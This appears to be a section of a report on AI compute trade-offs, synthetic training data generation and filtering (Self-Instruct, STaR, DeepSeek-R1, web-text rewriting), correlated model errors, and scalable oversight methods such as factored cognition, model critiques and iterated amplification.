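All of these counts depend on how much computing a model needs to do a task well. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that if developers improve a model by having it use 100 times as much computing on each task, the same machines can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. The 77,000 streams would then do as much work as 770 did before. Using the extra computing for training instead would also make each token more expensive, but by much less. Ord estimates that ten times as much training makes a model about three times as expensive to run.

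Extra thinking can also make a model no cheaper than a person. Epoch AI put the cost of an hour-long software task at $1 to $10 for GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. If the next, harder kind of task needs 100 times as many tokens at the same price per token, it costs $100 to $1,000, and the engineer is usually cheaper. Ord therefore suggests that the first systems to match people at a job might cost more than those people. This would probably be temporary, since the price of a given level of performance has been falling quickly.

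A developer producing training material has to trade quantity against quality, because both require time on the same chips. A million carefully reasoned solutions may take as much computing as 100 million quick ones. The quick ones are a better use of that computing only if the checker can reliably pick out the good solutions.

### Increasing returns

If training a model more and running it more can substitute for each other, extra computing may be worth more than it seems. Epoch AI makes this argument by writing an AI model's output as *f*(*T*, *I*), where *T* is the computing used to train the model and *I* is the computing used to run it. Output could be lines of code of a certain quality or correct solutions to problems.

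The argument has two premises. The first is that doubling the computing for running a model doubles its output, because the developer can run twice as many copies. So *f*(*T*, *I*) = *g*(*T*) · *I*, where *g*(*T*) is the output per unit of running. The second premise is that a developer can cut training by a factor of *x* and get the same output by increasing running by a factor of *x*ᶜ:

$$f(T, I) = f(T/x,\; I x^c)$$

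This has to hold for any *x*, so take *x* = *T*. The right-hand side becomes *f*(1, *IT*ᶜ), and by the first premise this is *g*(1) · *IT*ᶜ. Since *g*(1) is a constant,

$$f(T, I) \propto I \cdot T^c$$

Epoch AI estimates that *c* is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If *c* is 1, doubling the computing used for training doubles output, and doubling the computing used to run the model doubles it again, so twice the total computing gives four times the output. A company that doubles its human staff gets only about twice the work, because it has to train each new person separately.

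Villalobos and Atkinson's results suggest that *c* varies from about 0.6 to 2. In the board game Hex, a weak program could get by with a tenth of the training if it searched about 40 times as much at each move, which makes *c* about 1.6. For a strong program, searching about 13 times as much cut the training needed by a factor of about 40, so *c* was only about 0.7. For training a small language model on more text, their figures imply a *c* of about 0.6, so doubling everything triples output. For tasks where a model can make many attempts and a program can check them with little compute, cutting training by a factor of a thousand took a million times as much compute to run the model. There *c* is 2, and doubling everything would multiply output by eight. A high *c* also means that running more copies is a poor substitute for better training.

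These trades work only over a limited range. When checking the results takes a lot of work, making more attempts can replace at most about a factor of ten in training compute. No number of attempts by a tiny model will produce a good legal memo. Epoch AI replies that the argument only requires the trades to work while the ratio of training compute to running compute stays between two fixed limits, because a developer can scale both up together in small steps. Even this can't continue forever, because if output kept growing faster than compute, generating a token would eventually take less than one operation, which is impossible. For any particular task, more training also stops making a useful difference beyond some level.

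Within those limits, growth could keep accelerating. Epoch AI imagines an economy in which AI systems make chips and all the new chips go into training and running AI. Each time the stock of chips doubles, the growth rate eventually rises by a factor of 2ᶜ. Epoch AI calls this a toy model because, among other things, its chips never wear out.

The first premise is the weaker one when the copies produce training material. A thousand copies answering a thousand customers do a thousand times as much useful work as one copy. But a thousand copies writing exercises about the same topic may write many that are nearly the same, and the developer would then get much less than a thousand times the value.

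### Shared errors

The overlap between different models' errors gives a rough minimum for the overlap between copies of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Across 349 models on another, whose questions mostly had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

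Comparing the models' wrong answers with random choice exaggerates how unusual the models are, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people who fail an exam question often pick the same one too. It is harder to explain in this way why overlap grew with accuracy, even across developers and architectures. As a developer improves its models, other models may therefore become less useful for catching their mistakes.

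*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. All 37 gave the same wrong answer to one of these questions, and 36 did so on each of six others. With ten options per question, such close agreement may sometimes mean that the answer key is wrong. A person could find out by checking the seven questions in an afternoon, but a panel of models could not, because nearly all of them would give the same answer.

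Shared errors also distort the results when one model checks another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong. A copy checking another copy is an extreme case, and may even reject the occasional attempt that avoids their common mistakes.

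### Similar answers

Copies can also give too little variety in their answers to requests that have no wrong answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were, on a scale with a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82, and two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote exactly the same motto.

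For comparison, Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will be far more alike. They compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same kind of prose. This doesn't explain all of it, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

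Their own count of ideas is more informative than the similarity scores. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. People might do the same, because the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this on a small group of online workers, but discarded the results because they suspected that most of the replies came from chatbots. Wenger and Kenett provide better evidence on people, which *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarises. On standard creativity tests, models' answers resembled one another substantially more than people's did, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured.

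### What prompts, sampling and other models recover

The simplest way to get more variety is to choose each token more randomly. Jiang and colleagues tried a setting called min-p, which allows a lot of randomness but rules out very unlikely tokens. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this result shows little about sampling in general, because human ratings collected by min-p's own developers gave no evidence that it increases variety. More randomness also makes copies take different paths, but too much produces nonsense.

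Changing the request works better, at least on some measures. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five new wordings on twelve topics. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled a measure of how many independent ways the answers varied (from 13.8 to 44.8). With the best wordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas, weighted by how common each was, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. They also couldn't classify 39% to 45% of the new answers, compared with 20% before. A new wording therefore changes how the answers read and makes the most common idea less dominant, but it may not add many ideas.

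Asking for several ideas at once looks more promising. In the time experiment, 132 of the 750 answers listed several metaphors. These lists supplied most of the rare metaphors, and 26 of the 37 metaphors that appeared occurred only in lists. Of the answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used the river. A developer who needs twenty different exercises should therefore probably ask one copy for a list of twenty ideas and give each idea to a separate copy, instead of asking twenty copies for one exercise each. Nobody in these studies tested that arrangement directly, and the lists came mainly from five of the 15 models.

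Using other base models helps a little with errors as well as style. On the larger leaderboard in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by another 8. Two otherwise typical models with neither in common still chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. This fits the earlier finding that 32 model judges supplied only about two effective votes. A second developer's model is worth including among the checkers, but a third and fourth will probably add less than paying a specialist to read a sample of the answers all the models agree on.

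## Using copies to write and filter training material

Writing answers with copies of a trained model takes so little effort that most of the work in a round goes into choosing what to ask for and which answers to keep.

### One round, step by step

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at hospital arithmetic, such as drug doses and drip rates.

1. Choose the prompts. Nurses write a few thousand problems with answers, and the developer sets some of them aside for the final test. Copies write variations on the rest, such as the same drip for a child instead of an adult.
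2. Sample many answers. Sixteen attempts at each of 10,000 problems make 160,000 answers. At 1,000 tokens each, the training machines in the earlier example could write them all in under three minutes, even at a quarter of their training efficiency.
3. Check the answers. A program compares each final dose with the known one, and a model or a person can check whether the explanation makes sense.
4. Remove duplicates. Twenty nearly identical solutions teach little more than one.
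5. Balance the difficulty. Out of 16 attempts, a problem with an 80% solve rate yields about 13 right answers, while one with a 5% solve rate yields about one. Keeping everything would fill the training set with problems the model can already solve, so the developer might keep at most four answers per problem.
6. Mix in human material, such as demonstrations and ordinary text, to preserve skills that the generated answers don't exercise.
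7. Train the model on the mixture.
8. Test it on the nurses' unseen problems. Problems written by a copy could share the training material's blind spots.

The developer should also train a second model for just as long on the human material alone. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the first model improved because of the generated answers or because of the additional training.

Pretraining follows a similar sequence. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that the Korean company SK Telecom trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, some of them generated. Its developers first filtered the text and removed duplicates, then set the proportions of different subjects, and finally scored each text's difficulty to help decide the order of training.

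### What the checker lets through

Suppose a model answers 20% of problems correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker keeps 18 of the 20 right ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones. So 18 of the 26 kept answers, or 69%, are right.

If the checker instead accepts 30% of the wrong answers, it keeps 24 of them along with 18 right ones. Only 43% of the resulting training set is right, even though the checker judged 74 of the 100 answers correctly.

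When problems are harder, a larger share of the answers that pass the filter are wrong. At a 2% solve rate, 1,000 attempts give 20 right answers and 980 wrong ones. The better checker keeps 18 of the right answers and 98 of the wrong ones, so only about 16% of the kept answers are right.

The general rule is easiest to see with odds. If *s* is the solve rate, *a* the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

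$$\frac{\text{right answers kept}}{\text{wrong answers kept}} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

Keeping only the answers a checker accepts multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the checker's acceptance rate for right answers divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones. This ratio is 9 for the better checker, so odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, and odds of 1 to 49 become 9 to 49. The table gives the share of kept answers that are right when the checker accepts 90% of right answers.

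| Solve rate | Accepts 30% of wrong answers | Accepts 10% | Accepts 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 43% | 69% | 96% |
| 2% | 6% | 16% | 65% |

Because generating attempts takes little compute, a stricter checker is usually better, even if it rejects many right answers. A checker that accepts 45% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones is 45 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. At a 20% solve rate, 92% of the answers it keeps are right. The developer needs twice as many attempts to collect the same number of right answers as with a checker that accepts 90% of them.

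Adding a second checker multiplies the odds again, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two independent checkers with ratios of 9 have a combined ratio of 81. If 2% of the original answers are right, one checker raises the share of right answers among those kept to 16%, and two raise it to 62%. A second copy of the same model will probably accept most of the wrong answers that the first accepted, so its ratio on the remaining answers may be close to 1.

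An average over all the problems can hide this failure. Suppose the model has an 80% solve rate on half the problems and a 2% solve rate on the other half. With the better checker, 86% of all kept answers are right, but 84% of the kept answers to the hard problems, the ones the developer most wants the model to learn, are wrong.

To measure the two acceptance rates, people have to label a sample of the answers, including some that the checker rejected. Reading only the accepted answers shows how many of them are wrong, but not how many good answers the checker rejected. The developer should measure the rates separately for easy and hard problems.

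### Expanding a few seed tasks

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write tasks and then trained it on them. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. To get new instructions, they repeatedly showed GPT-3 eight existing ones, six written by people and two by the model, and had it continue the list. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for each new instruction.

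The inputs GPT-3 wrote for some tasks favored one answer. For a task about spotting grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences. Wang and colleagues fixed this by having the model pick the answer first for classification tasks, such as "ungrammatical", and then write a sentence to fit it. To limit repetition, they added an instruction to the pool only if its wording overlapped with every existing one by less than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

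The final dataset had 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples, about 470 for every seed task. The filters removed repeated and malformed material, but none of them tested whether the answers were right. One of the researchers read 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable.

Training on this material still raised GPT-3's score on a set of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained on human labels, scored 40.8. But the original GPT-3 often wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should have. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from learning what an answer looks like, which wrong answers can teach nearly as well as right ones. Human ratings on a second test fit this explanation, since they barely improved beyond about 16,000 instructions.

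Correct answers did help. GPT-3 performed 10% better when it was trained on answers that had all been rewritten by a later InstructGPT model. Generated tasks helped less when plenty of human material was available. They raised the score of a model trained on a large human-made set from 49.5 to 51.6. People supplied the 175 seeds, wrote the 252 tasks in the second test, and graded the results.

### Keeping reasoning that reaches a known answer

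In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) added a check for correctness. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as where you put your grapes just before checking out. They showed the model ten worked examples and had it write its reasoning and an answer to each question. If the answer matched the answer key, they kept the reasoning.

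This gives the model nothing to learn from on questions it gets wrong. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and added the reasoning to the training set without the hint. They then went back to the original GPT-J, trained it on everything they had kept, and repeated the process with the newly trained model.

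After several rounds, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%, or to 68.8% without the hints. A GPT-J trained on the answers alone reached 60.0%. On school mathematics problems, the method raised accuracy only from 3.1% to 10.7%, and the hints made little difference. The model usually failed to produce a derivation that reached the right answer even when it was given the answer.

Some of the reasoning that reached right answers was circular: it only asserted that the chosen option had the property the question asked for. The odds rule gives an estimate of how much of the accepted reasoning is unsound. Suppose sound reasoning always reaches the right answer and unsound reasoning amounts to a guess. With five options, the check accepts all of the sound reasoning and 20% of the unsound, a ratio of 5. If half of the reasoning is sound before the check, 83% of the accepted reasoning is sound. With yes-or-no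 questions, the ratio is only 2 and the share falls to 67%. With long sums, where a lucky guess is very unlikely, nearly all of the accepted reasoning is sound.

Sampling more randomly doesn't solve the problem. Zelikman and colleagues found that it produced more right answers from bad reasoning and led to worse models. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, warns that this training often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. This is probably because every training example ends in success, so the model never sees when doubt would be appropriate.

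STaR requires far less human writing than a full set of demonstrations, since people explain only ten answers. But it still relies on crowd workers to write all the questions and on an answer key to check the model's answers.

### DeepSeek-R1's 800,000 samples

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a much larger filtered set. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, first trained a model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without demonstrations. R1-Zero could solve hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

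DeepSeek therefore collected several thousand of R1-Zero's correct, readable solutions. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural style, another model rewrote more examples to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek started a new training run with these examples, then used the partly trained model to produce the main set of training examples. The model answered each prompt several times, and DeepSeek kept only correct answers, discarding any whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

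This gave about 600,000 samples of reasoning. DeepSeek added about 200,000 more on writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, partly by reusing an earlier model's training data. The total was 804,745 samples, three-quarters of them in mathematics and programming. The samples average 5,355 tokens each and total 4.3 billion, or about 0.03% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain the underlying model.

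Most of the checking relied on fixed rules, such as comparing a number with the known answer. Where rules were not enough, another model compared the answer with a reference. For 7,655 programming-contest problems, DeepSeek had no access to the official tests, so a model wrote programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek threw out tests that known correct solutions failed, which keeps the checker from rejecting right answers. It then chose tests that caught known wrong solutions, which lowers the share of wrong answers the checker accepts.

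People still supplied the reference answers and the example solutions used to validate the tests. Annotators also checked the reasoning a model had written for the less mathematical tasks. Very few people wrote complete solutions.

### Learning from a teacher or from oneself

DeepSeek trained R1 on these samples, so R1 was learning from an earlier version of itself. DeepSeek also used them to train several smaller models, which were learning from a stronger model.

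In R1's own training, the version trained on the samples scored 78.1% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, up from 74.0% for the previous version. On another mathematics test, the score fell from 95.9% to 95.4%. The larger gains were in areas such as code editing, and DeepSeek attributes them to the other material it had added.

The smaller models gained much more from training on R1's answers than on their own. According to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), DeepSeek reported an average score of 71.55 for a model distilled from R1 and 58.45 for a counterpart trained only with reinforcement learning. The gap was much smaller in a similar comparison by the French company Mistral, where the scores were 60.71 and 58.91.

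Training a model on its own answers mostly sharpens what it can already do, while a stronger teacher can supply solutions that the student would almost never find. In the odds rule, *s* is the solve rate of whichever model writes the answers. If the student solves 2% of a set of problems and the teacher solves 85%, the teacher's unfiltered answers will be correct far more often than the student's answers, even after a checker with a ratio of 9 filters the student's.

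*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) shows how few examples it can take to train a model on another model's solutions. The researchers had R1 solve 920 old AIME contest problems and trained a model with 32 billion weights on all of its solutions. R1 was right 85.4% of the time, so about 134 of the solutions were wrong. The distilled model still consistently beat models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of problems. The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1.

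Developers with weaker models can improve them by training on text from stronger ones. SK Telecom used stronger open models as well as its own to generate text for A.X K2. The developer of the strongest model has no better model to learn from, so it has to either create a better teacher, for example by giving its own model much longer to think, or rely on information from outside the model.

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) tests using a program as that outside source. Models wrote small simulators in which each variable depends on others by a fixed rule. A simulator might link a drug to a protein and the protein to the size of a tumour. A question might then be how big the tumour would have been if the patient had taken the drug, and running the program gives the answer. A model improved at such questions after training on simulators it had written itself.

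The low solve rate matters less here because the computer supplies the right answer even if the model would nearly always get it wrong. But the answer is right only about the simulated world. When a small model translated a real scale for judging stroke severity into a program, the best method produced a correct version in only 52 of 100 attempts. Astorga and colleagues avoided this problem in much of their training by using invented variables with meaningless names. Their self-training result also covers only one round.

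It can be hard to know whether a model has learned only from itself. DeepSeek reports that it added no synthetic data when pretraining R1's base model, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero may therefore have learned something indirectly from those models.

### Rewriting web text for pretraining

Copies can also produce text for the first stage of training. The usual method is to give a model a web page and have it rewrite the content more clearly. Unlike in the other recipes, the facts come from the page, and the model contributes mainly the wording and structure.

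In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on model-written text helps. They used a model with 7 billion weights to rewrite pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, and to write new textbook chapters from keywords. They trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion weights, on up to 200 billion tokens of text, and measured how well these models predicted unseen text from 15 sources.

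Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text. But with large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same prediction accuracy as web text alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%.

Textbook chapters did worse, and training on them alone gave clearly poorer predictions than training on web text. A mixture with one-third textbook chapters overtook plain web text only after about 20 billion tokens, and for small training runs the best share of chapters was often below 5%. Kang and colleagues say this resembles model collapse, the loss of quality that can follow from training on generated text.

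A stronger rewriting model didn't help much either. An 8-billion-weight model wrote better rewrites than a 3-billion-weight one, but a 70-billion-weight model did no better than the 8-billion one, and its Wikipedia-style rewrites were consistently worse. This is the opposite of what happens in distillation, and it makes sense if the rewriting model only has to preserve facts already on the page. It also keeps the compute needed for rewriting down, since a smaller model is enough.

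The speed-up may be smaller for a leading developer. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web text, and rewriting helps partly by cleaning up bad pages, so a developer who already filters carefully has less to gain. Their results also suggest that larger models tolerate less generated text, and they tested no models close to the size of the current leading ones.

*It's All Training* (2026) seems to contradict the finding about purely generated text, but the two results concern different abilities. The paper describes a pretraining set generated entirely from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A small model trained on this set could answer questions straight away. The same model trained on web text gave no valid answers until it had further training, and even then trailed by more than ten percentage points. The generated text was designed to teach question answering, whereas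 Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted many kinds of human writing. A larger model trained on the generated set also declined to answer questions on about 67% of the subjects outside its source articles, compared with 7% for a web-trained model. Declining is better than inventing answers, but the high rate shows how little the model had learned beyond those articles.

Rewriting can lose information. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the rewritten documents averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals, partly because the researchers capped the length of the rewrites. They kept the originals in the training mixture and tested how many different rewrites of each document were useful. Developers can test such choices on small models first. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varied the prompt, the generator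 and the source text, trained a new model on 21 billion tokens for each combination, and then used the best combination to produce 486 billion tokens.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 20-trillion-token training mixture that includes more than 8 trillion generated tokens. Of these, about 6.5 trillion are web text, 1 trillion are in languages other than English, and 0.8 trillion are code. The team trained its largest model on 17 trillion tokens from the mixture. Generated text makes up roughly 40% of the mixture, more than the 30% that Kang and colleagues found best, but one successful model isn't enough to tell whether a smaller share would have worked better.

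Trinity Large uses 13 billion weights per token, so by the earlier formulas, training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If a model with 8 billion weights wrote the 8 trillion tokens, it would have needed about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, or a tenth as many. If chips generate text at a quarter of their training efficiency, the writing would have used about 40% as much chip time as the training, plus some for reading the source pages.

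In this recipe, people write the rewriting instructions and the tests, but nobody has to label individual documents. Nearly all of the knowledge comes from the original pages, which millions of people wrote.

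## Judging work that is too hard for one labeler

STaR had an answer key and DeepSeek had tests, so a program could tell right answers from wrong ones. Many valuable tasks have no such check, such as judging which of two designs for a city's public transport is better. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out that people's opinions on this may be far from the best possible, and that each label based on how the finished system performs would take about ten years to get.

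In other cases a person could judge the work, but only at great cost. A labeler comparing two summaries of a novel has to read the novel first. If that takes ten hours at $20 an hour, the pay for one comparison rises from about $2 to more than $200.

Labelers who can't tell which answer is better will still pick one if asked, and nothing in the dataset distinguishes their guesses from well-founded choices.

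### Splitting the task among people

If a question is too big for one person, several people might each answer a small part of it. Researchers call this factored cognition when each person can do their part without knowing the larger question. Small parts also make convenient training data, since a developer can record thousands of people working for ten minutes but not for ten years.

*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a test from autumn 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematics and code. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. In 48 hours of work on 40 problems, the players solved four. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours of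 solo work would have solved 32. The comparison is rough because the players were new to the format and only 25 of the problems had more than five players.

Forty-one players worked in turn on one problem, for nearly seven hours in total, and did not solve it, probably because of one faulty line of code. To find the fault, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, which was very hard to do in a ten-minute turn. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes and sometimes spending a whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players could do small jobs, but they struggled to divide a problem into them and to notice when an earlier one had gone wrong.

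The research non-profit Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument when each person sees only part of it. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument, such as a smaller claim with its quotations, and estimated how likely that step was to be true. An argument passed only if every step passed.

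Judges who saw only the main claim could not tell true claims from false ones. With the larger arguments, which averaged about four steps, the best settings passed 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. True claims therefore passed about 10 times as often as false ones, which is the ratio used in the odds rule for checkers. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results. Under another reasonable setting, 12 true claims and nine false ones passed, for a ratio of only 1.4.

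In eight of the nine false claims that passed, the judges didn't notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review suggested that they were older, and one was a college graduate, but the opposing expert couldn't easily fit this into a short quotation. A judge who sees one step can catch a bad inference in it, but will have trouble noticing what the whole argument leaves out.

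### Summarising books in layers

The best-known use of factored cognition for training is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books, although the model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. They split the work into small tasks, and a model did most of them.

1. A program cut each book into short passages.
2. Labelers wrote summaries of some passages as demonstrations, and the model then improved through comparisons and reinforcement learning.
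3. The program joined the summaries of neighbouring passages, typically 10 to 13 of them, and the same model learned to summarise the result.
4. Repeating step 3 on the new summaries eventually produced a single summary of the whole book.

A labeler judging the final summary had to read only the summaries one level down, not the whole book, which would have cost more than 50 times as much per label. Training didn't have to cover every part of a book either, because a model trained on only the opening passages and the first summary of summaries could handle the rest.

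The summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. They often left out important details or missed the broader context. The fully trained model's best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir covered his healthcare law and the killing of Osama bin Laden, but left out his childhood and his marriage. A version of the model trained only on demonstrations introduced a woman called Laura, who had breast cancer, without explaining who she was.

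Summarizing in layers makes omissions hard to repair. If the summary of chapter 3 leaves out a quarrel that explains the ending, neither the higher layers nor the labeler who judges them receives that information. Wu and colleagues also found that retraining changed the model's summaries, so the higher layers received text unlike what they had trained on. Improving the lowest layer first generally led to better summaries one layer up.

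Current models can read an entire novel at once, so they no longer need this method for novels. But a labeler checking a summary still has to read the book or rely on someone else's account of it.

### Critiques written by a model

A model can also help a labeler by pointing out possible faults in an answer. This works well when a fault is hard to find but easy to confirm. For instance, if the model flags a year in a summary as wrong, the labeler can check it in seconds.

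*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that labelers who received a model's critiques reported more faults than unaided labelers in about the same amount of time, and gave the answers lower ratings. They took about as many faults from the critiques as unaided labelers found. The number of reported faults rose most for minor faults and omissions, but it also rose for serious faults and factual errors.

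The labelers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used, either because the critiques were good or because the labelers accepted them too readily. The model learned to write critiques from the same group of labelers, so it probably made them more careful about faults they already knew how to recognise. That is useful, but it doesn't show that critiques help people judge work beyond their ability.

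In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms.

False alarms do more damage when real faults are rare. Suppose 20 out of 100 programs contain a serious bug, and a critic finds it in 80% of those programs but reports an imaginary bug in 30% of the good ones. The critic issues 16 correct warnings and 24 false ones. If each warning takes five minutes to check, a labeler needs 200 minutes to check them all, probably much less than it would take to read 100 programs closely. If only two of the 100 programs have a bug, the same critic issues about 31 warnings, of which 95% are false, and the labeler will probably start to ignore them. As the generator improves and bugs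 become rarer, the critic therefore has to raise fewer false alarms to stay equally useful.

False alarms can also affect what the model learns. If the critic regularly objects to an unusual but correct way of writing code, the model will learn to avoid it.

### Iterated amplification

In all these methods, the labeler's help improves only if someone improves the helper. Christiano and colleagues proposed training the helper on the answers it helps produce. A person answers a question with help from several copies of a model, and a new model learns to give the combined answer directly. Copies of the new model then help the person answer harder questions.

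Suppose a planner wants to know which of two tram lines would cost less over thirty years.

1. In the first round, the model can answer only small questions, such as what a similar line cost in another city. The planner splits "Which line is cheaper to build?" into five questions of this size, gives each to a separate copy, and combines the answers. She treats questions about maintenance and disruption in the same way. The developer then trains a new model on many of these questions and combined answers, until it can answer "Which line is cheaper to build?" by itself.
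2. In the second round, the planner starts with the question about total cost. She splits it into five parts, including construction, maintenance and disruption, and copies of the new model answer each part directly. She combines their answers, and the next model learns to estimate the total cost directly.

The planner reads only five answers at a time, but the result draws on about 25 small ones. With five parts at every level, the result after ten rounds would draw on nearly 10 million small answers. Christiano and colleagues describe the ideal outcome as a model that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

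Combining the answers also involves value judgements. The planner has to decide how much money the city should spend to spare shopkeepers a year of roadworks. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and the rules of the game determined who won. Here, only the planner's choices define a good answer, so the model has to learn what she values as well as how to estimate costs.

Having a person split every training question and combine the answers would be too expensive, so the method trains a second model to imitate how the person does both. This model then generates the training data.

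### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small computational tasks. In one of them, the model learned about a fixed shuffle of 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after up to 63 repetitions. This question can be split into simpler ones. For example, one can find where an item lands after 32 shuffles by finding where it lands after 16, and then where an item starting there lands after another 16. The other tasks included finding the shortest route through a network and evaluating a long chain of definitions.

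Models trained with amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computing. Ordinary training required tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split questions and combine the results, plus answers to the most basic questions, such as where one shuffle sends an item. This difference matters because it is often much easier to explain how to break a problem down than to solve it.

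But a program rather than a person split the tasks, using rules the researchers already knew were right. The researchers also chose tasks with known answers so they could measure success, and every question the program produced was of a kind the model was already training on. Realistic tasks would need many more examples. EleutherAI, a research group, later used splitting to get GPT-3 to do arithmetic that it couldn't otherwise do. People also know how to split arithmetic problems, so neither experiment shows whether a planner could split up the work on a transport system.

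### Thinking longer, then learning the answer

A model that reasons at length before answering splits up some of the work itself. It can try an approach, check a step and start again. A developer can then distil the resulting answers into the next model.

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems when it uses 1,000 reasoning tokens per problem, and 70% when it uses 100,000. Running it on 100,000 problems with 100,000 tokens each takes 10 billion tokens, which the training machines in the earlier example could generate in about three hours at a quarter of their training efficiency. The next model, trained on the answers, might solve 60% with 1,000 tokens and 80% with 100,000, and the developer could repeat the process.

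Toby Ord worries that developers could use such a loop to build much better models without larger training runs, which would undermine rules based on how much computing a training run uses. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) examined Ord's arguments in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's governance team wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely.

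In every period Ruiloba Portilla studied, longer thinking improved scores less and less, and beyond some number of tokens it stopped helping. Models with more training scored higher with the same amount of thinking. On a test of difficult science questions, one group of models needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that models with about ten times as much training reached with 111,300. That is 14 times as many tokens, though Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. Both figures are rough because they come from comparing groups of different models.

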